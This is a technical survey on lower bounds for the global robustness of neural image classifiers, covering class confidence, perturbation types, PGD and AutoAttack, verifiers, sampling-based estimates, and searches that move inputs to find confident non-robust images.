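# Lower bounds on the global robustness of neural classifiers from adversarial search over sets of inputs

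## Classifier confidence, perturbations and attacks on one input

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or kinds of animal. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a slight change to the input, often too slight for a person to notice, can change the class. Most work on this weakness examines one input at a time. Global robustness concerns every input the network could receive, including inputs that nobody has collected. Nobody can test them all, but a search can look for the worst case, which is the input with the highest confidence that an allowed change can still push into another class. The confidence of any input that can be pushed into another class this way is a lower bound on the confidence in the worst case. The search described here starts from many inputs at once and alters both the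 inputs and the changes made to them. It was developed from attacks on single inputs and uses the same basic methods.

### Scores and class confidence

For each class the network computes a number, the score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, the work that introduced the search over many inputs, define class confidence as the score of one class minus the highest score of any other class. For a network D, an input x and a class c:

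C(x, c) = D(x)_c − max D(x)_k, where k runs over all classes except c

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck, so it classifies the picture as cat. The class confidence is a class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 for cat, −1.5 for dog and −5.0 for truck. Only the class with the highest score can have a positive confidence, and a confidence of zero means a tie for the highest score.

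Class confidence is calculated from the raw scores, so it can exceed 100 and its scale differs between networks. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the network's answer to every input unchanged but turns a confidence of 1.5 into 15, so confidences from different networks cannot be compared directly. The percentages that many programs display next to an answer are a different measure. They come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For the picture above, softmax gives 81% cat, 18% dog and under 1% truck.

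### Perturbations and their ranges

A perturbation is a rule for changing an input, together with a range for the amount of change. In the examples below, a picture is a grid of pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The most studied rule is the L-infinity perturbation, which limits only the largest change to any pixel. An attacker can change each pixel by a different amount between −ε and +ε, and so has 784 amounts to choose for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

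Brightness leaves only one amount to choose, which is added to every pixel. Occlusion blackens a patch, and in one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's examples the patch is a three-by-three-pixel square at the centre of a handwritten digit. Once the patch's position and size are fixed, there is no amount left to choose. Occlusion can turn those nine pixels from white to black, so an allowed perturbation can be visible. All these rules clip pixel values to the valid range, so a pixel at 0.95 brightened by 0.1 becomes 1, not 1.05.

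### Local robustness and projected gradient descent

A network is locally robust at an input, for a given type of perturbation and range, if no perturbation in that range changes its answer. If at least one does, the input is non-robust. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a network that answers "truck" for a picture of a cat and for every permitted variant of it is locally robust there. Experiments on attacks usually report a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification the attack fails to change.

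A single-input attack searches the permitted variants of one input for one that the classifier answers differently. For brightness, trying a few hundred values comes close to a complete search. With 784 amounts that vary independently, a near-complete search is infeasible, so attackers follow gradients instead. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the common benchmark.

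1. Choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's softmax share. For the cat above it is −ln 0.81, or about 0.21. If cat's share fell to 30%, the loss would be 1.20.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Under L-infinity, PGD uses only the sign and moves every pixel up or down by the same small step α.
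3. Project. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.
4. Repeat, and afterwards run the whole procedure again from other random points within the permitted range.

The update is x_new = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))), where L is the loss and Π is the projection. For example, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a random start might move a pixel from its original value of 0.50 to 0.51. Three upward steps would then take it to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, and the projection would return the last value to 0.53.

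The random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks and a gradient only leads to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that they had trained on perturbed images to make it resistant. It classified 98.8% of the unperturbed test images correctly. With ε = 0.3 and one start, PGD reduced its accuracy on the same test images to 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 starts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100.

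The same group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much higher loss maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

### Stronger attacks on a single input

The conjecture was about how high the loss gets, and much of the later progress came from noticing that a high loss is not quite the goal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy. When the correct class's share is very close to 100%, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% ordinary accuracy, an improved PGD using cross-entropy left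 79.7% robust accuracy, while another attack in the same evaluation left 40.7%. Researchers call this gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as a defence looking strong because it conceals gradients, not because it has removed the weakness.

A better-aimed loss takes the highest score of any other class and subtracts the score of the correct class. That is class confidence with the sign reversed, and it is positive exactly when the answer has changed. Cross-entropy has no such dividing line. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a case from one CIFAR-10-style task with ten classes, in which two perturbed versions of the same image come out in the wrong order:

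| Version | Share of correct class | Share of best other class | Cross-entropy | Class confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | 0.402 | unchanged |
| B | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | −0.503 | changed |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects version A over version B, although A is still classified correctly. The probability lost by the correct class in A is spread over many wrong classes, so none of them overtakes it, whereas in B most of it has gone to one wrong class.

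The usual benchmark attack in 2025 and 2026 is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four methods. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as non-robust if any of the four succeeds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking for robust image classifiers.

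Newer attacks do as well or slightly better with less computing. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, apply the margin idea to softmax probabilities instead of raw scores. Paired with one existing method, their attack found more non-robust images than AutoAttack on all 29 RobustBench networks they tried, in a quarter of the time, though the gain never exceeded 0.15 percentage points. SDM, the attack of Liu and colleagues, first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers the probabilities of the less likely wrong classes so that the leading wrong class rises. Against a large network for ImageNet photographs, it made 70.31% of the answers wrong, compared with 70.52% for AutoAttack, and needed about 3 hours on one graphics processor instead of 112. Liu and colleagues compared SDM with PGD,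 Auto-PGD, AutoAttack and an older margin-based attack, but not with the attack of Xie and colleagues, so which of the two newer attacks performs better remains open. Such claims deserve some caution because, as *AttackBench* (2024) points out, each new attack tends to win under its own experimental settings and computing budget.

### What a successful attack proves, and a failed one does not

To check a successful attack, one only has to run the network on the original and perturbed inputs, compare the two answers, and confirm that the perturbation lies within its range. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the perturbation, and even a lucky guess would do. A successful attack shows that the input is non-robust, and later discoveries can't change this.

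An attack can fail either because no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer or because the search missed one that does. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack as computing a lower bound on the worst loss among the permitted variants of the input, and a stronger attack may raise that bound.

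Adversarial searches often miss perturbations that would change a network's classification. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, using the original networks where they could get them. They measured lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported for all but one network, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 64.25% to zero for one MNIST defence. AutoAttack also misses some perturbations. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks against one CIFAR-10 network, they measured a robust accuracy of 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack, which had therefore missed a perturbation for about one test image in a hundred.

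Only a proof can show that no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof, commonly by computing lower and upper limits on each class's score that hold for every permitted variant of the input. If the lower limit for the answer's class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, the input is locally robust. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in practice its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Faster verifiers use looser limits and can fail to prove that a robust input is robust, so their failures are as inconclusive as failed attacks.

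In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small four-layer networks for MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. They ran α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025, on each network for up to five minutes per image. All ten networks reached about 99.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.007, the share of images that the verifier could prove robust averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so accuracy seems to be a poor guide to how many images a verifier can prove robust.

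### Why robustness for all inputs needs a confidence threshold

Local robustness cannot be extended to all inputs by requiring that no allowed perturbation ever change an answer, because no useful classifier can meet that requirement under L-infinity. Suppose a classifier takes a single brightness x between 0 and 1 and gives "light" the score x and "dark" the score 1 − x. Its answer changes at 0.5. If a perturbation can shift x by up to 0.05, it can change an input of 0.52, classified as light, to 0.47, classified as dark. The non-robust inputs lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. Reducing the maximum shift to 0.001 narrows this interval, but any maximum shift above zero leaves some non-robust inputs around 0.5.

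The same reasoning works for photographs. If a picture that the network labels "cat" is gradually blended into one that it labels "dog", the label switches somewhere along the way, at a decision boundary. The pictures just before and just after the switch can be arbitrarily similar. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states the general result that any classifier on real-valued inputs that gives more than one answer has a non-robust input, however small ε is. Better training can move the boundary but cannot remove it, and nobody would want it to, since a picture halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no clearly correct label.

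Brightness and occlusion perturbations change an image only in particular directions, so a network can be immune to some of them. For example, a network that ignores the middle of the image is immune to a black square there. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore limit their claim to non-trivial perturbations, and they state it without a proof. The claim is plausible for a network that does use those pixels, because the winning class leads by very little close to the decision boundary, and blacking out nine pixels can easily reduce its score by more than that lead.

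*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by giving the network an extra output for inputs too close to a boundary to certify. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the network unchanged and consider only inputs whose class confidence reaches a threshold. Confidence is zero on the boundary, so any positive threshold excludes the boundary itself, but how much of the surrounding strip it excludes depends on how fast the scores change. In the light-and-dark example, confidence grows evenly with distance from 0.5, and a threshold just above 0.1 excludes every non-robust input. A deep network's scores can change much faster in some places than in others, so an input with high confidence may still be one allowed perturbation away from another class. The minimal globally robust bound is the lowest threshold that excludes all such inputs. Attacks on a few chosen images cannot be relied on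 to find a value close to it.

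## 2016 to 2023: bounds from inputs that stay fixed

Early work assessed the robustness of a whole classifier by running single-input attacks and verifiers on many inputs, one at a time. Researchers took the inputs from a dataset or drew them at random, then combined the results into a share, an average or a probability. Some of these combined figures have rigorous error limits, but the limits do not bound the classifier's confidence on the worst input.

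### Shares and averages over a dataset

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, started from the distance ρ(x) between an input x and the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They measured it as the largest change to any pixel and derived two statistics for a chosen limit ε:

adversarial frequency = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

adversarial severity = E[ρ(x), given that ρ(x) ≤ ε]

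Frequency is the probability that an input from the data distribution is non-robust. Severity is the average distance among the non-robust inputs, so a smaller value is worse. If four images have distances of 5, 15, 30 and 60 brightness steps and ε is 20, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 10.

An exact search for the nearest such input was intractable, so Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each image in which the network behaves as a linear function. Their networks consist largely of ReLUs, neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Within the region, no ReLU switches between those two states, so every score is a linear function of the pixels. A linear program, which can be solved quickly, then finds the nearest point in the region where the runner-up class ties with the top class. A closer point may lie outside the region,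 so the method can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. The measured frequency is therefore a lower bound on the share of test images that are non-robust.

With ε at 20 of the 255 brightness steps, the new method found a frequency of 7.15% for LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, where an older search found 1.32%. After LeNet was retrained on images from the older search, that search found only 0.99%, but the new method still found 6.97%, so most of the apparent improvement came from measuring the network with the same search used to retrain it. A CIFAR-10 network with 91.3% accuracy had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 steps. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists both statistics as measures of global robustness. Neither accounts for class confidence, so a non-robust image with a confidence of 50 adds as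 much to the frequency as one with a confidence of 1.

In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) counted changed pixels instead of measuring the size of the change. An image's maximum safe radius is the largest number of pixels that an attacker can set to any value without changing the predicted class. They defined global robustness as the average of this radius over a test set, and their tool computes lower and upper bounds on that average.

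The tool first tries changing each pixel on its own, then every pair, then every set of three, over a grid of values. If no set of t pixels changes the class, the image's lower limit rises to t. For the upper limit, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the class changes, then removes the unnecessary ones. The number of sets grows exponentially with t, but the first step can already give an estimate close to the final one. For 5,300 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the midpoint between the limits was 1.97 after the single-pixel step, and the final average was 2.1.

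These limits bound an average over 5,300 known images, so the next image may still have a radius of zero. The smallest radius over all possible inputs would be no more useful, because every classifier that gives more than one answer has some input beside a decision boundary, where the radius is zero. The same problem affects ρ. The worst case over all inputs is uninformative for any distance to the decision boundary, so robustness measures based on such distances have to use an average or a distribution.

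### Probabilities for random inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case definitions are too strict where nobody is attacking the network. Real inputs follow some probability distribution, and a failure on an input that almost never occurs may be acceptable. They proposed this condition for two inputs x and x′ drawn from the distribution:

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − p

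Here f is the network, δ is the distance within which two inputs count as close, k limits how fast the output may change, and p is the tolerated probability of failure. To check the condition, Mangal and colleagues' algorithm treats two copies of the network as one larger program. It uses abstract interpretation, which analyses many inputs at once, to find regions that contain every failing pair but may also contain harmless ones. It then estimates the probability of failure by sampling inside those regions, which is more efficient than sampling everywhere because ordinary draws would rarely include a rare failure. The algorithm returns yes or no on whether the probability of failure is within p. Mangal and colleagues presented it without experiments.

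*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimated the probability that a random perturbation of one input causes a misclassification. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) applied this method to a working network, averaging the results over a sample of images from one class. In gRoMA, a perturbation is harmless if it changes the score of that class by less than a set threshold. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.07 and no pixel changed by more than 0.04.

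The gRoMA evaluation tested a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy on 100 images per class, taking less than 21 minutes for each class. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane test focused on one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, which may partly explain the higher score. These scores are far higher than robust accuracies under attack because gRoMA averages over random perturbations of each image and then over images. An image can score 99.9% even if an attacker can always find a perturbation in the remaining 0.1%.

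### Why a precise average leaves the maximum open

Levy and colleagues attached an error limit to their scores with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent draws whose values all lie in an interval of width R, it states:

Pr( |sample average − true average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt² / R²)

They allowed an error t of 0.05 and, assuming a normal distribution, set R to ten standard deviations of the observed scores. This put the probability of a larger error below 0.16% for every class. Without that assumption, R must be 1, because the scores are probabilities and are only certain to lie between 0 and 1. With n = 100, the bound on the probability of a larger error is then 2 · exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The tolerance of five percentage points is also more than twelve times the gap between the highest and lowest class, so it cannot support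 the ranking of the classes.

More images would tighten the limit on the average. To see what that means for the worst case, give every input a value v, equal to its class confidence if it is non-robust and to zero if it is robust. The highest v anywhere is the maximal globally non-robust bound. Suppose v can range from 0 to 100 and averages 1 over 10,000 random images. With t = 2, Hoeffding's inequality gives

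2 · exp(−2 · 10,000 · 2² / 100²) = 2 · exp(−8) ≈ 0.0007

so the true average is almost certainly below 3. An average of 3 still allows 3% of all inputs to have a value of 100. A million images would reduce the tolerance to 0.2 with the same certainty, but even a true average of exactly 1 allows one input in a hundred to have a value of 100.

A sample can also miss rare failures. If one input in 100,000 has a value of 100 and no other exceeds 5, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the inputs with a value of 100. The worst input may even be an image that the data distribution never produces, in which case a larger sample would not find it either.

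The highest confidence at which an attack succeeds is more useful than the average. Suppose an attack succeeds on two of three images, with confidences of 7 and 3, and fails on the third, with a confidence of 12. The success at 7 proves that the classifier is non-robust at least up to that confidence, regardless of the results on other images. Attacking every image in a sample and keeping the highest confidence at which an attack succeeds therefore gives a lower bound.

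Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used two versions of this method as baselines for their own search, which reached much higher values. Dataset sampling uses collected images and can do no better than the most confident non-robust image among them. Random sampling draws from the whole input domain, including images nobody has collected, but it covers almost none of that domain. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

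### How far an output can move for any input

An upper bound requires a proof that also covers the inputs outside the sample. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) proved one for a different quantity, the output variation, which is the furthest a given output can move, over all inputs in the domain, when no pixel changes by more than a fixed limit. They placed two copies of the network side by side, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input, and looked for the largest difference between the outputs. Earlier exact methods had used the same arrangement, but neither of the two exact methods they tested finished within 24 hours on a network with only 64 hidden neurons.

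They improved the method by recording the difference between the copies at every neuron as well as at the output. They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs compute max(0, a + 0.5b) and max(0, b − 0.5a), and the output is the first value minus the second, or zero if that is negative. If each input can shift by up to 0.1, the largest possible output shift is exactly 0.2. With the recorded differences, the calculated limit is 0.3, because each hidden value can shift by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Without them, the limit is 1.5, because the calculation uses only the range of each hidden value, 0 to 1.5, and one copy could be at the bottom of that range while the other is at the top.

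For larger networks, Wang and colleagues divided the calculation into blocks of layers and replaced most ReLUs with linear limits. These shortcuts can make the result too high but never too low. On four networks small enough to solve exactly, the result was about 13% to 40% too high.

No exact answers were available for larger networks, so the lower end of the interval came from an attack. PGD searched around every image in the dataset for the largest output variation, and the largest value found overall is a valid lower bound on the maximum output variation over all inputs. The true maximum lies between this value and the upper end of the interval.

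Also in 2022, Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced a successor, GROCET, in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. It propagates linear bounds backwards through the layers on a graphics processor and tightens them by splitting the problem into cases according to whether a neuron's value rises or falls. The table gives the intervals for one output of each network, with a pixel limit of 2/255 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

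| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Lower end, PGD over the dataset | Upper end, twin networks | Upper end, GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,416 | 0.347 | 0.578 | 0.446 |
| MNIST | 3,872 | 0.453 | 0.874 | 0.718 |
| MNIST | 5,824 | 0.519 | 1.521 | 1.412 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,352 | 0.817 | 291 | 261 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,816 | 1.136 | 1,287 | 848 |

For the smallest network, GROCET took 0.3 hours instead of 4.8, and the upper end of its interval is 29% above the lower end. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the upper end is about 320 times the lower end. Most of that gap probably comes from the linear limits, whose errors accumulate with each layer. PGD may also account for some of it, since it searched only near the collected images, but the interval alone does not show how much.

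Wang and colleagues also trained the larger CIFAR-10 network to keep GROCET's upper bound low. The bound fell from 848 to 55.8, while test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. They gave no PGD value for the retrained network, so the actual output variation may have fallen much less.

### Why output variation does not settle the class

Output variation is the right measure when the output is a quantity. In a case study, Wang and colleagues used a network that estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image. They proved that a perturbation of up to 2/255 can shift the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's largest error on the dataset was 0.0730. Together these add up to 0.1298, and the controller stays safe for errors of up to 0.14. The 0.0568 bound holds for every image in the chosen domain, but the 0.0730 comes from a fixed dataset, so an unseen image with a larger error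 could invalidate the safety conclusion.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that output variation doesn't determine whether a classifier's answer changes, because the answer depends on which score is highest. If a perturbation raises every score by 10, the output variation is at least 10 but the answer stays the same. If cat leads dog by 3.0 to 2.9, a rise of 0.2 in dog's score alone would change the answer. They add that the work on output variation deals mainly with L-infinity perturbations.

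The upper end of the interval limits how far any output score can move. It guarantees that an input keeps its class if the winning score would stay ahead even after falling by the full limit while a rival's score rose by the same amount. The lower end, from PGD, shows only that some score moved by 0.347 on some image, and that image may have kept its class throughout.

### One perturbation for several fixed inputs

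Work on universal perturbations also examines many inputs together, but applies the same perturbation to all of them. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) considered k fixed images and an attacker who must add the same pattern to each. They computed a guaranteed minimum for the number of images the network still classifies correctly.

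Attacking each image separately cannot show whether a single perturbation would change the class of every image. Suppose one image changes class only when it becomes brighter and another only when it becomes darker. Neither is robust, but no single change in brightness works on both. A verifier that handles the two images separately finds a perturbation for each and cannot prove that no common one exists. An exact analysis of k images needs a copy of the network for each image, with up to k times as many binary variables, so Banerjee and Singh used linear bounds that they tightened jointly across the copies.

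Their result covers the worst permitted pattern, but only for those k images. If the images are chosen at random, it can be used to estimate statistically the accuracy over the whole distribution, which is again an average over inputs. The search for the most confident non-robust input is nearly the opposite, because it changes the images and gives each its own perturbation.

### Fixed inputs in 2025

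Research on fixed inputs has continued alongside the newer search. In 2025, Bosman, Berger and colleagues replaced the single average with a full distribution in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they looked for the critical ε, the largest L-infinity limit on changes to the image at which a verifier can still prove that the class stays correct. They searched 200 limits between 0.001 and 0.399 with a form of binary search that runs two verification attempts at once and stops one when the other makes it unnecessary. Each image took nearly two hours on average.

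The study covered 12 MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. For 11 of the networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. The values did not differ significantly between training and test images. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can differ greatly in how much extra perturbation they tolerate, and comparing their distributions makes this visible. A distribution also gives some indication of what to expect from similar images, but 100 images are too few to confirm that the curve holds for one-in-a-million cases. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

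Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the time needed to verify a fixed set of images. Their verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that activate similar neurons, analyses each one separately up to an intermediate layer, and then analyses the group as a whole. Merging the images earlier, at the input, works poorly because even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the usual ε. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes one suspect image for separate analysis and continues with the rest. This was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one, and in the best case it cut 24 hours to 6. The result is exact for every image in the set, but they state that it guarantees nothing about unseen images.

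In August 2025, *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) introduced a different kind of guarantee, which extends to unseen inputs but is probabilistic. It defined tower robustness as the probability that the network correctly classifies a random neighbour of a random input. Mu and Lim objected to worst-case measures because one rare failure counts as much as many common ones. Their method draws random neighbours of each test image and uses an exact binomial test to decide whether the share of errors is at most κ. For example, two errors in 30 draws do not support the conclusion that the error rate is 1% or less.

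If q is the probability that an image passes the test and α is the test's significance level, their limits are

(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − κ + κq / (1 − α)

With κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and q = 0.9, tower robustness lies between about 0.80 and 0.9995. A network at the upper end could still misclassify some permitted variant of every image, if those variants make up only one in 2,000 of each image's neighbours.

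## 2019: letting the search move the input itself

Every lower bound described so far came from fixed inputs, either taken from a dataset or drawn at random. In *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019) let the search move the inputs too. They criticized single-input attacks for examining only the surroundings of known images and for needing each image's correct label, which is unavailable for images that nobody has collected.

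### Pairs of nearby inputs with different classes

Hu and colleagues define a global adversarial pair as two inputs x₁ and x₂, anywhere in the input space, that satisfy

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε and f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂)

where f(x) is the class that the network gives to x. They measured distance by the largest difference in any pixel, so each image is an allowed L-infinity perturbation of the other and both are non-robust. The definition compares the network's two answers with each other, so it needs no correct label. To find such pairs, Hu and colleagues maximized a loss L(f(x₁), f(x₂)), which grows as the two outputs move apart, over all pairs within ε.

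Their first family of attacks alternates between the two images:

1. Take a starting image and a copy of it with slight random noise.
2. Hold the second image still and attack the first with PGD, using the second image's class as the label to move away from. The projection returns any pixel that is more than ε from the second image.
3. Swap the roles, so that the first image stays still and the second moves.
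4. Record the pair and repeat.

Each image's permitted range is centred on the other image, which also moves, so the two images can both end up more than ε from where they started. Suppose a pixel is 0.50 in both images and ε is 0.1. The first image can move to 0.60, the second to 0.70, the first to 0.80 and the second to 0.90. After two rounds the pixel has moved by 0.4 in the second image, although the two images were never more than 0.1 apart at the end of a step. A single-input attack would have kept the pixel between 0.40 and 0.60. Hu and colleagues also tried simpler gradient methods in place of PGD, including one that takes a single step of size ε.

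An alternating attack can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so the second family adds random sampling. It begins with 10 rounds of the alternating attack for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. Each later round draws 59 candidate pairs of images near the current pair and picks the one with the highest loss. To draw a candidate, the method chooses a midpoint, preferably along the gradient, and places the two images on opposite sides of it, at most ε apart. After picking a pair, it fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, to the highest losses so far. It uses this distribution to set the probability of accepting the new pair. The method sometimes accepts a pair with a lower loss, which lets it leave a local peak.

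### Ordinary and hardened networks

Hu and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network with 99.43% accuracy and a larger CIFAR-10 network, VGG16, with 94.25%. Both had an eleventh class, "meaningless", trained on several thousand images of random noise. They also trained hardened versions on images perturbed by PGD. The limit ε was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. Each global attack ran for 100 rounds from 100 test images and again from 100 noise images, giving 10,000 pairs per set. The attack rate is the share of those pairs whose two images the network classifies differently. For single-input PGD, it is the share of images whose class the attack changed.

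| Network | Starting images | Single-input PGD, attack rate | Global PGD, attack rate | Global PGD, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Test | 29.59% | 99.94% | 10.18 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Noise | 49.44% | 100.00% | 6.58 |
| MNIST, hardened | Test | 3.88% | 99.50% | 8.61 |
| MNIST, hardened | Noise | 0.00% | 99.58% | 12.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Test | 43.92% | 99.71% | 11.30 |
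| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Noise | 0.00% | 98.33% | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | Test | 21.19% | 98.26% | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | Noise | 0.00% | 95.88% | 3.03 |

The benefit of moving the input is clearest for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on noise images. Single-input PGD didn't change the class of any of them, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the network handles noise reliably. The global version started from the same kind of image, moved to a decision boundary and found pairs in over 98% of its rounds.

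Hu and colleagues concluded that hardening a classifier with single-input attacks gives little or no defence against global ones, but the attack rates are weak evidence for this. Global adversarial pairs exist all along any decision boundary, so a search that is free to move its input should succeed close to 100% of the time even against an ideal classifier. Counting successes by round also favours global attacks, because a search that has reached the boundary can add another success in every remaining round. A rate of 95.88% means about four failed rounds out of 100 for each starting image.

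The average loss is more informative. Hardening more than halved it on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, hardening slightly reduced the loss for searches that began at test images but almost doubled it for those that began at noise. Hardening may therefore have helped less, or even done harm, far from the data, although losses from two separately trained networks are not strictly comparable.

The sampling method usually reached higher losses than global PGD, the alternating method. On the ordinary MNIST network, its final pair had a higher loss for 97 of 100 test images and all 100 noise images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its final pair had a higher loss for only 12 of 100 test images.

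### What a worst-case bound still required

A high loss shows that the two outputs are far apart, but it doesn't show that the network was confident about either image. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and the first image scores 10.0 for cat, 9.9 for dog and −12 for truck, while the network classifies the second image as truck. The loss is about 22.6, although the class confidence of the first image is only 0.1. In another pair, the first image scores 10 for cat and −5 for both dog and truck, and the network classifies the second image as dog. The loss is only 15.0, but the class confidence of the first image is 15. Maximizing the loss would therefore select the first pair, even though the second contains the more confident non-robust input.

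The definition of a pair sets no minimum confidence, so a pair with almost tied scores on both sides of a boundary counts as much as one the network classifies confidently. But in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) count a pair against the network only if the network is confident about both images.

Hu and colleagues suggested that the maximum loss over the whole input space could, "loosely speaking", measure global robustness. On the ordinary MNIST network, the highest loss found when starting from test images was 20.44 with global PGD, 23.40 with the single-step version and 24.93 with sampling. Each value is a lower bound on the true maximum loss, but they computed no upper bound.

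Hu and colleagues could still have computed the missing bound from their pairs. Both images in a pair are non-robust, so the higher of their two class confidences is a lower bound on the confidence of the worst input. They instead reported attack rates and losses, and their search did not try to raise that confidence.

### The objection that such inputs never occur

A search that can go anywhere may end at images that no camera or scanner would produce. Some of Hu and colleagues' searches started from noise and ended with two nearly identical noise images that the network assigned to different real classes. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) objected that such a search cannot ensure its images have a meaningful true label, and that images found from a random start almost certainly have none. But Hu and colleagues also showed MNIST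 pairs that a person might read as an 8 or a 4, including one from a search that started with a random image.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives the objection some experimental support. It describes a classifier trained on 66 million synthetic images of curves. The researchers knew exactly which images the generating process could produce. Ordinary attacks found many adversarial examples, but these lay outside that set. Restricting the search to the set, or adding small perturbations to the training data, made the attack over 90% less effective. Nobody knows the corresponding set for photographs, so the figure may not apply to them.

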